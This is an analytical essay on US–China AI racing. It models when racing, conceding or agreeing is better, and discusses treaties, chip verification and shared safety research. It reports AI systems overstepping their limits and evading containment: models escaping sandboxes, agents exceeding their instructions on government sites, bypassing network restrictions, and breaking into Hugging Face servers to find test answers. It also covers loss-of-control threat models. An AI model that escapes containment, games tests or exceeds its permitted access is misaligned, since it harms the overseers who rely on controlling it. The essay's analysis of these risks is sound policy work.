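D affects Tan's players only when a side thinks its AI is safer than its rival's. That side then has an extra reason to go first, worth D times the difference in safety. With a D of 20 and a difference of ten percentage points, this adds 2 to the 1.4 in the example. The more such a side fears catastrophe, the more reason it has to rush, and both sides can believe that their own AI is the safer one.

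### Slowing down without a treaty

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change how fast they develop AI over time, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, and more likely the further ahead it gets. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

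Whether companies race or keep level with safety research, called pacing, depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it would be to race from a safe starting point. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and pacing can't last. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these boundaries, either can happen. When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

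High risk deters these companies because the leader controls the danger. When the leader slows down, the most advanced AI gets no further ahead of safety research, at least until the follower catches up. Above the upper boundary, the leader gains from a period of safety even if its rival never stops racing. Slowing down has no such effect in Tan's model. Patience can also help, because a long race grows more dangerous over time and a patient company gives more weight to those later dangers. Someone who counts every generation equally is about as patient as possible.

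But if capability is already far ahead of safety research, waiting for safety to catch up may not be worthwhile for the companies, and they keep racing. Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If g is one half and a company can hide its progress for six months, it can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The longer a company can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to speed up in secret.

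In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and each company may suspect that the other will never stop. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust they might stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust they are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because a company may then prefer to wait and stop second. Still, knowing whether a rival has stopped can allow both to stop. Armstrong and colleagues were worried about companies knowing exactly how close their rivals are, which can provoke a sprint.

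In both models, companies earn money until a disaster occurs, and no company can win outright. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. They seem most useful for the period before either country can win outright, because a threat to resume racing can keep a rival cooperating only while there is still a race, and a decisive strategic advantage would end it. When Abraham and colleagues repeat their game over many rounds, they similarly find that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Cooperation may therefore become harder to sustain just as the technology becomes most dangerous.

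### How much danger racing adds

Leaders of AI companies vary widely in their estimates of the overall risk. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have put it at 10% or more, Altman calls it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, thinks it is probably not negligible. A state deciding whether to race needs to know instead how much racing would change the risk.

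Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates the gap between racing and coordinating for three competing companies. The dangerous period begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies would get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

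Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving it from the model, and also tries 25%. The benefit of delay comes partly from the same scenario, which assumes that outside assessors and a government cap on risk would reduce the danger from 75% to 40%. Gan sets the rate at which safety research makes AI safer to match that reduction. If safety research taught people nothing, going slower could increase the danger, because people would live with unsafe systems for longer.

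Some people expect delay to teach us little about AI safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument, which they don't accept as a reason to race, that alignment researchers need advanced models both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety work. Delay would probably still teach researchers something, since they can learn a good deal from existing models, but perhaps not everything they need to know about the next ones.

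Still, in the scenario figures the answer depends heavily on the starting risk. If racing lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 25%, the relative loss is 58%, more than the 37.5% the running example allows even when a rival's victory is worth nothing. In Gan's lower case, the regime of assessors and caps reduces the danger from 25% to 10%, so racing lowers survival from 90% to 75%, a relative loss of 17%. That would be too much if $V_A$ is 0.8, about break-even if it is 0.5, and acceptable if it is 0.1. These figures compare companies that race with companies under common rules, so they are only a rough guide to a race between states.

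Gan also finds that one company slowing down achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because the others slow down only partially. In September 2026, six large AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company can still choose its own speed.

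### A developer that stopped

OpenAI twice halted work on its most advanced models in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the second pause, which became public in late September, came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites.

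A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says that on 20 September an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI decided not to restart that training run. OpenAI's pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the new models with tools.

According to Condon, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again. In October, OpenAI said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

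So a leading developer can slow down while it still has rivals. This counts against the simplest version of the race, in which nobody dares to stop first. OpenAI's slowdown also casts doubt on Tan's prediction that "warning shots", accidents short of a global disaster, will not slow anyone unless they change the payoffs, because it came after such accidents. Tan could answer that the payoffs had changed, since OpenAI's own agents had caused the incidents and lawmakers were putting pressure on the industry. Harm that falls on one company can affect its decision to race, whereas ruin shared by all developers cancels out of that decision.

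The second pause also left much of OpenAI's business running, including ChatGPT and the service it sells to outside developers. The Chinese report says that Anthropic had also slowed down after similar incidents, moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspending non-essential training. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January both Hassabis and Amodei had said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. All this looks more like the Trust world than like Preemption.

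This evidence is much weaker for states than for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic operate in the same country under the same courts, and neither expects the other's success to end its way of life. Their enmity on the impartial scale is presumably low, and a company that loses its lead can try again with the next model. Each could also pause without giving up the American lead over China. A government that believed second place meant permanent subjection would have far more to fear from even a short pause.

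*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and intended to stay ahead. The pauses don't show what either government would do if it thought it was about to lose.

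## Whether it matters for safety which state leads

The break-even rule has so far given humanity the same chance of survival whichever state leads. To allow for one government being more careful than another, let $q_i$ be the chance that state i leads, $r_i$ the risk of extinction or AI takeover if it does, and $V_i$ the value of the future if humanity survives under its lead. The expected value of the future is then a sum over the states:

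$$\sum_i q_i(1-r_i)V_i$$

Suppose a liberal victory is worth 1 and an authoritarian one 0.8. If the extinction risk is 10% when the liberal state leads and 20% when its rival does, a liberal lead is worth 0.90 and an authoritarian lead is worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The difference is 0.26, of which 0.18 comes from better values and 0.08 from greater safety. In the running example, racing raises the liberal state's chance of leading from 0.5 to 0.8. The tolerable loss in that example rises from 6% to 9% because a liberal lead now also makes survival more likely.

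An authoritarian lead can also have the higher expected value. If the liberal state's risk is 30%, its lead is worth 0.70, and the rival's lead is worth more whenever the rival's risk is below 12.5%. At 10%, for example, the rival's lead is worth 0.72. Helping the liberal state win would then make the future worse in expectation, even if the race itself added no danger.

The table shows how low the rival's risk has to be before its lead is the better one.

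| Risk if the liberal state leads | $V_A$ = 0.8 | $V_A$ = 0.5 | $V_A$ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Never better | Never better | Never better |
| 30% | Below 12.5% | Never better | Never better |
| 60% | Below 50% | Below 20% | Never better |
| 95% | Below 94% | Below 90% | Below 50% |

A rival's greater caution can make up for its worse values only if the liberal state's risk of disaster is higher than $1 - V_A$. Someone who puts $V_A$ at 0.1 would have to think that a liberal lead had more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster before preferring a rival's lead. So a difference in caution between Washington and Beijing can reverse the ranking mainly for people who already think the two futures would be fairly similar in value.

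### Why an American lead might be safer

OscarD expects a Chinese lead to be more dangerous than an American one. Most research on misaligned AI has come from the West, and his impression is that far fewer people in China understand the problem deeply. He grants that this partly reflects the West's lead in AI research as a whole. If China overtook the United States, it would presumably have more leading researchers, some of whom would work on safety. They could also read published Western work, so the West's larger body of safety research should lower the risk whichever country leads.

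His other reason is the size of the lead. The United States is ahead, so China could probably gain only a narrow lead, with both countries racing recklessly to avoid falling behind. An American lead could be wide enough to leave time for safety work. OscarD thinks a three-month safety pause is more feasible for a country that is a year ahead than for one that is a month ahead. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote in Situational Awareness that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". If they are right, much of the difference in risk comes from the size of the lead and would exist even if the two governments were equally careful, so a narrow American victory might be nearly as dangerous as a narrow Chinese one.

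A wide lead has a less certain effect on the risk of war. OscarD thinks a country far behind might recognise that it would lose a war, but it might also become desperate, or refuse a lopsided bargain because accepting would mean losing face.

The time a lead provides is probably more useful now than it was a few years ago. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Using them to study those dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment goes wrong.

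### Whether leaders spend their lead

A lead in AI improves safety only if the leading state gives up some of it by slowing down. OscarD himself says that whether American decision-makers would slow down at the crucial moment "is another question".

Whether safety work is worth a delay can depend on $V_A$, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a liberal state that goes as fast as it can has a 90% chance of winning and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Six months of safety work would halve that risk to 10% but lower its chance of winning to 70%. The risk if the rival wins is 20% in either case. Spending the six months raises the expected value of the future from 0.78 to 0.82 if $V_A$ is 0.8, but lowers it from 0.73 to 0.65 if $V_A$ is 0.1.

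The people who most dread a rival's victory therefore have the strongest reason to build a lead, but they are also the least inclined to use it for safety. This is a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan, which asks the United States to do both. The plan still works if the lead is so wide that a six-month delay for safety work barely lowers the state's chance of winning. If that chance fell only from 90% to 88%, the safety work would be worthwhile even at a $V_A$ of 0.1.

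The US lead over China may be narrowing. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, 周 (2026) points to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. It came fourth among 189 models in tests by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. 周 concludes that the gap at the frontier keeps shrinking. China is still behind, but a leader with a rival this close has little time to spare.

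American companies have given up some of their time. OpenAI, for example, has paused its training twice. Anthropic has also committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, whatever its competitors do. President Trump has mostly treated the lead as something to protect. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

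Trump had been slightly less absolute the day before, when he accepted that AI needs some regulation but gave no specifics (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

Trump's tone had changed by November. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting adds little detail. Trump seems more willing to talk about safety than he was in September, but he has not offered to give up any of the American lead for it.

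### What safety rules would cost

Some precautions would use up very little of a lead. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) estimates the effect of measures such as California's SB 53, which was already law, and New York's RAISE Act. These bills mainly require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. They also bar companies from retaliating against whistleblowers.

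Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models, and Alexander estimates their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a company would have to spend $25 million to do the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He expects safety campaigners to ask next for outside audits and for chips that report their location, which might add another 1%.

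Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. Adding 2% to the cost of training would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to one. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage, the United States would lose between three and six days.

Selling China advanced chips would reduce the American lead far more. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such sales would cut the American advantage to about two to one. By the same logarithmic rule, a lead of one to two years would shrink to between four and seven months. He finds it strange that some people who oppose safety rules because of China, including Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, have also supported selling chips abroad.

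He isn't even sure that safety rules would slow the United States relative to China. Secure data centres would help contain hostile AIs and also keep out Chinese spies, and chips that reported their location would be harder to smuggle. If Americans visibly took safety seriously, Chinese officials who wanted to do the same might win their internal debates more easily. Light rules now might also prevent an accident that would frighten a government into imposing much heavier ones.

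This is a strong argument for the rules whose delay he estimated. In the earlier example of a state with a 90% chance of winning, suppose the rules lowered its risk of catastrophe only from 20% to 19%. At a $V_A$ of 0.8, they would be worthwhile unless they cut its chance of winning by more than five percentage points. At a $V_A$ of 0.1, the limit would be about one point. A few days' delay would probably reduce its chance of winning by less than that.

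However, the 2% covers only documents, tests and audits, not the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A delay that long could use up the whole lead if the United States slowed down alone. Alexander replies that most campaigners for a pause want China to pause too. He also accepts that stricter rules could slow American AI substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage, leaving the United States less room for delay.

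### Why the Party might be careful

Even a government that doesn't care about humanity has reason to fear an AI it can't control. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI that escaped human control could end its rule. The Party also has the means to act on this fear, because it already tells companies what they may do. Chinese courts have protected workers whom employers wanted to replace with AI, and Beijing has rejected some chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell, apparently to support China's own chip industry. Although these decisions were not about losing control of AI, they suggest that the Party will accept slower progress to protect something it values more.

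One commenter on OscarD's essay recalled an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher and Nobel laureate, described meeting a member of the Politburo who took AI takeover very seriously. Hinton came away thinking China was more likely than the United States to do something about it. This is a second-hand account of one conversation, so official documents are better evidence.

According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), China first included loss of control in an AI safety framework in September 2024. The framework said that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later, an expanded version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

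Beijing has also started to make more specific rules. In May 2026, it issued guidelines for AI agents, which act with much less supervision than chatbots. Under the guidelines, developers must improve how well they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and officials say they are speeding up research for a broader AI law. But The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies, as Anthropic has.

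The bluntest warning appeared on 16 November in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. 青 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, which would make it weak evidence of a change in policy.

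青 also did not ask anyone to slow down. The essay recommends laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans, along with room for industry to experiment. It proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The passage about human survival is one sentence in a long list of problems that includes deepfakes, attacks on power grids and unequal access to computing power.

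An earlier commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), shows the limits of this caution even more clearly. It discusses an incident in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a closed cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers. The commentary treats the incident as evidence that losing control of AI is a real danger and that the United States pays too little attention to safety. But it also criticises the European Union for holding back innovation with overly strict regulation, and it rejects the idea that people should respond to the danger by refusing to develop AI.

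Beijing disliked Amodei's call for a slowdown almost as much as Trump did. A Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*). Amodei had also asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips, so this hostility doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that treated both countries alike.

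### Whether a warning would reach the top

The Party's fear of uncontrollable AI will prevent a disaster only if someone notices the danger and officials listen. A worried engineer in a Chinese laboratory would have to report the problem through official channels, because speaking publicly could bring punishment. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the illness later named COVID-19. An official whose career depended on catching up with the United States might not want to hear that a promising model was dangerous, or might order a superficial fix and report that the problem was solved.

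American engineers have more ways to raise the alarm. They can go to the press, members of Congress or the courts, and SB 53 gives them some legal protection. But public scrutiny has limits. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that the US government's system for checking new models before release is voluntary. The system would also have missed the Hugging Face incident, which began inside a private research environment before any release.

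Outsiders would find it even harder to judge the safety of China's most advanced work. Chatham House argues elsewhere that Beijing cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential models and training processes. If American officials can't see how careful China is, they may assume the risk is high. Under the formula, that assumption strengthens their case for racing even if it is wrong.

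The pressure to catch up also discourages caution. In August, Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government test environment, so Chinese models can evade restrictions much as American ones have. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and other Chinese AI leaders now talk openly about AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match humans but do not yet expect it to far surpass them. If so, they may see less risk of takeover than the Qiushi essay describes.

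The Party's interest in staying in power could also be a reason to hurry. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government that fears losing power to AI may also fear losing it to a foreign country with better AI, and its power to order companies to stop also lets it order them to go faster.

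The American government also has the power to intervene. In June, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. If China ever leads, the state would probably have brought its developers under central control by then. OscarD thinks this could reduce racing between Chinese companies and leave more time for safety, though he expects the effect to be fairly weak.

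This leaves a lot of room for disagreement about $r_L$ and $r_A$. Suppose someone gives even odds to the two cases above. In the first, the risk is 10% if the liberal state leads and 20% if its rival does. In the second, the risks are 30% and 10%. On average, humanity's chance of survival is 80% if the liberal state leads and 85% if the authoritarian one does. With $V_A$ at 0.8, a liberal lead is worth 0.80 and an authoritarian lead 0.68, so the liberal lead is still better, although it is slightly less safe. The tolerable loss in the running example is about 5%, close to the 6% when both states were equally safe. If $V_A$ were 0.95, the authoritarian lead would be worth 0.81, and the small difference in safety would make it the better outcome.

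## Racing, conceding or agreeing

Whether a state should race depends on what it would do otherwise. In the running example, the alternative is restraint, under which the liberal state still wins half the time. But the state could also concede, leaving advanced AI to its rival, or try to agree with the rival on a slower project that neither controls alone. Many arguments about racing are never resolved because defenders compare it with conceding while critics compare it with agreement.

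### An early simulation

In July 2024, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum posted a simulation of the United States' choice between racing, conceding and agreeing on transformative AI. The term means AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did. The author assigned a value of 0 to extinction and an average value of 1 to futures in which a multinational consortium built the technology without time pressure, and acknowledged that the other averages were guesses.

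| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The US concedes and China builds AI alone | 15% | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| A joint project builds AI | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

The author expected China to be more careful without a rival close behind, and to have more time to consult its people and reverse any attempt to grab power. After conceding, the United States would still share its safety research and try to persuade other countries not to build the technology.

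In each simulated race, the author drew a random arrival date for each country and counted the country with the earlier one as the winner. Racing had a slightly higher average value than conceding (0.754 versus 0.722), which surprised the author. The inputs are now old. For example, the median American date was 2037, and forecasts have since moved a good deal earlier. The exercise still helps show which guesses decide the answer.

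One of them can be inferred from the result. If an American win is worth 0.855 and a Chinese win 0.64, an average of 0.754 means that the United States won only about 53% of the races. That is strangely low for a country the author thought was a year ahead, and it comes from drawing the two countries' dates independently. Each date had a 70% chance of coming from an early scenario centred on the mid-2030s and a 30% chance of coming from a late one centred on about 2060. In 42% of the runs, the two dates therefore came from different scenarios and were typically about 25 years apart. But if the technology is hard to build, it is presumably hard for both countries. The author noticed the problem but couldn't find an easy way to fix it. If the United States always kept its one-year lead, it would win every race, and racing would be worth 0.855.

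The conclusion also depends on the assumption that an American victory carries a 10% risk. With the other inputs fixed, racing becomes worse than conceding once that risk passes about 16%, or 24% if the United States is sure to win. The author's estimate of doom was about 55%, far above both thresholds.

However, anyone who raised their estimate of the risk from an American race from 10% to 55% would presumably raise their estimates for China too. That change multiplies the odds of catastrophe by eleven. Multiplying the Chinese odds by eleven as well raises the risk to 73% if China wins a race and 66% if it builds AI alone. Racing is then worth about 0.33 and conceding 0.29, so racing is still slightly better. General pessimism about AI is therefore a weak argument for conceding. A stronger argument would show that the race itself adds a lot of danger.

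The simulation leaves out war, for instance. If racing carried a 4% chance of starting a war that permanently ended civilisation, it would lose its whole advantage over conceding. The simulation also leaves out restraint. Suppose a careful United States had only a 5% risk of catastrophe if it won, and China, under less pressure, behaved as it would with no rival. Restraint would then beat racing as long as the United States still won at least 17% of the time.

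### When to seek a joint project

The author also asked how likely a joint project had to be for the United States to seek one instead of racing. A 10% chance of success gave an average of 0.748, just below racing, and a 20% chance gave 0.774. The break-even point, p, lies between them:

$$0.98p + 0.7225(1-p) = 0.754$$

This gives a p of about 12%, or about 51% if the United States were sure to win a race. The table shows p under other assumptions.

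| Assumptions | Break-even chance if the US wins 53% of races | If the US is sure to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The author's inputs, with the US conceding if talks fail | 12% | 51% |
| The US races if talks fail, but is ten points less likely to win | 9% | 15% |
| A joint future is worth 0.875, the average of the two race victories | 23% | 98% |
| Every China-led future is worth 0.1 | 45% | 86% |
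| Every China-led future is worth 0.1 and a joint one 0.525 | 95% | Never worthwhile |

In the first row, a government that fails to get an agreement concedes the race. In reality it could resume racing, having lost only the ground it gave up during the talks. For a country confident of winning, this option lowers the chance of success needed to justify talks from 51% to 15%. The American lead is therefore a poor reason to refuse talks, though it may be a reason to keep developing AI during them.

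The bottom rows are less encouraging. The author valued a joint future above an American one, but China, as a partner in the project, would presumably have a say in what followed. If a joint future is only as good as the average of an American and a Chinese victory, its main benefit is safety. Someone who values Chinese rule at 0.1 then has little reason to share control with Beijing, even if sharing it would nearly eliminate the risk of extinction.

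### A race that defeats its own purpose

The usual case for an American race assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument to try to persuade supporters of racing that together they make the race extremely dangerous.

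If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack the American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. China might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres and their power use would be hard to hide. China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety. The United States would also have to stop China from stealing the work to keep its lead, which would give China more reason to attack.

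If the military assumption holds, losing control is also more likely. The leader would need a very sudden jump in AI ability to gain a decisive advantage, because rivals could catch up or intervene if progress were gradual. Methods of control are least likely to keep up with such a jump. Even if they did, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country, and could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

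This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who accepts its assumptions. It is weaker against someone who wants the United States to keep a general lead in technology, a goal that Katzke and Futerman say doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

The argument about a preventive attack is the least certain part. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung discuss it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026. The three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that still looks harmless, especially while politicians treat superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion had visibly begun. They find other routes to war easier to picture. Governments might hand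 nuclear decisions to machines to save time, or each side might misjudge the other's strength because AI is much harder to count than missiles. Any of these mistakes could lead to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (The table in their paper fits their description only if the first number in each cell belongs to the state named in the column.)

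They infer that verification can be far from perfect. Let t be one state's confidence that the other will keep an agreement. Keeping it is better if

$$10t > 2t + (1-t)$$

which is true whenever t is above 1/9, or about 11%. But this low figure comes from making a solo race worth only 2. If racing alone were worth 9, because the winner would probably keep control of its AI and do well out of it, a state would need to be 50% confident. Above 10, no amount of trust would be enough.

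The simulation's numbers give a rough estimate of how confident the United States would need to be that China would keep an agreement before preferring one to racing. The threshold is about 20% if racing alone means a certain American win, worth 0.855, and a kept agreement is as good as a joint project. It rises to 76% if every China-led future is worth 0.1. If the joint future is also worth only 0.525, the United States would rather race alone however trustworthy China is. Whether this is a trust dilemma therefore depends on how bad each side thinks the other's rule would be.

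Katzke and Futerman admit that a state could rationally risk everyone's survival. In their example, American officials think building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, which the officials consider as bad as losing control, so they will build. An impartial person can instead give Chinese rule its own value, $V_A$. Suppose a Chinese project also has a 10% chance of losing control, and that a future in which nobody builds superintelligence is as good as a liberal victory. Holding back is then better if $V_A$ is above about 0.56.

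The physicist Arthur Compton took a more absolute view when discussing the fear that the first atomic test might vaporise the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any chance of ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman call this position extreme and say that cooperation doesn't require it.

### Catching cheats

Supporters of racing often say that China would sign an agreement and secretly break it. Arms treaties are rare partly for this reason. Katzke and Futerman cite work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think the main obstacle is that inspections must reveal enough to prove a state is complying without revealing enough to threaten its security. Treaties work best when armies and economies don't already depend on the banned technology and inspectors can tell it apart from civilian technology.

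AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody could depend on a system that didn't exist yet. That seems too optimistic now. The companies most likely to build superintelligence train their best models as commercial products, so an inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden project from a new commercial model. Katzke and Futerman also concede that their argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty that relied on counting chips would then stop working, so it might provide safety for years or decades, but not permanently.

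Special chips could help in the meantime. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe adding a small processor in a tamper-proof case to each AI chip to prove what the chip has been doing. If the two sides didn't trust each other's designs, each chip could carry a processor from each side and lock itself whenever the two processors disagreed. An international body would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one device in a thousand, it would have a 63% chance of catching at least one doctored device if there were a thousand of them, and a 95% chance if there were three thousand.

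This would be good at catching a state that needed many doctored chips to train a large model. It would be much worse at stopping theft, because a spy might need to break into only one device to copy a finished model. The inspectors would also have to deal with secret factories and stockpiles of ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie want national intelligence agencies to keep looking for both.

An agreement can be worth signing even if cheating is fairly likely. Suppose a kept agreement is worth 0.98, and that if China cheats successfully, the result is a rushed Chinese victory worth 0.64, as in the simulation. Signing is then better than an even race if the chance of successful cheating is below 66%, and better than a certain American win if it is below 37%. If every China-led future is worth only 0.1, these limits fall to 54% and 14%. So the people who most fear a Chinese victory also need the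 best inspections, and a weak treaty may satisfy only those who think such a victory would be less bad.

### Sharing safety research

Rendall and colleagues think that rivals could share safety research even if they never agreed to limit AI. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. A country that learned how to align AI could likewise publish the method. This would only require each state to want its own AI under control, which takes far less trust than a treaty. As a first step, Rendall and colleagues recommend inviting Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

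Shared research could matter as much as the choice between racing and conceding. If it cut each country's risk in the simulation by a quarter, the value of racing would rise from 0.754 to 0.785, a gain as large as the difference between racing and conceding.

Sharing a method for controlling AI has drawbacks. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success with alignment could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done. Reliable control also makes AI more useful, so a laggard that received the method might catch up faster. A method that prevents an AI takeover could help a tyranny last, too. If that tyranny would be better than extinction, an impartial person should still want even the worst government to know how to control its AI. If it would be worse ($V_A$ is negative), the conclusion reverses.

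### Postponing lock-in

An agreement could leave open whose values will last. For a few decades, it could keep anyone from gaining permanent power while governments change and people learn more about what a good future would be.

Whether this improves the future depends on how the two countries change during the agreement. Suppose each has an even chance of leading and $V_A$ is 0.5, so K is 0.75. If China has a 30% chance of becoming liberal during that time and the United States has a 10% chance of ceasing to be liberal, K rises to 0.80. If the chances are reversed, K falls to 0.70. Time to think is useful only if the people who will use it are not becoming worse. Someone who believes that American democracy is in decline, or that China is growing more repressive, could reasonably prefer to settle matters sooner.

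In the simulation, the joint project would arrive about twenty years later than an American one. That delay matters very little on the longtermist view, though it would be a serious loss for people alive today.

### Dividing the future

The two sides could also agree in advance that each will get a fixed share of the space resources that AI makes available. Take the running example with a $V_A$ of 0.1, and suppose the rival thinks just as poorly of liberal rule. If they race, the liberal state has an 80% chance of leading, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. An agreement would raise the chance of survival to 98%. If value is proportional to the share of space each side controls, the race is worth 0.656 to the liberal state and 0.224 to its rival. The liberal state should then accept any share above 63%, and its rival any share above 14%, so both do better than racing under any division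 that gives the liberal state between 63% and 86%.

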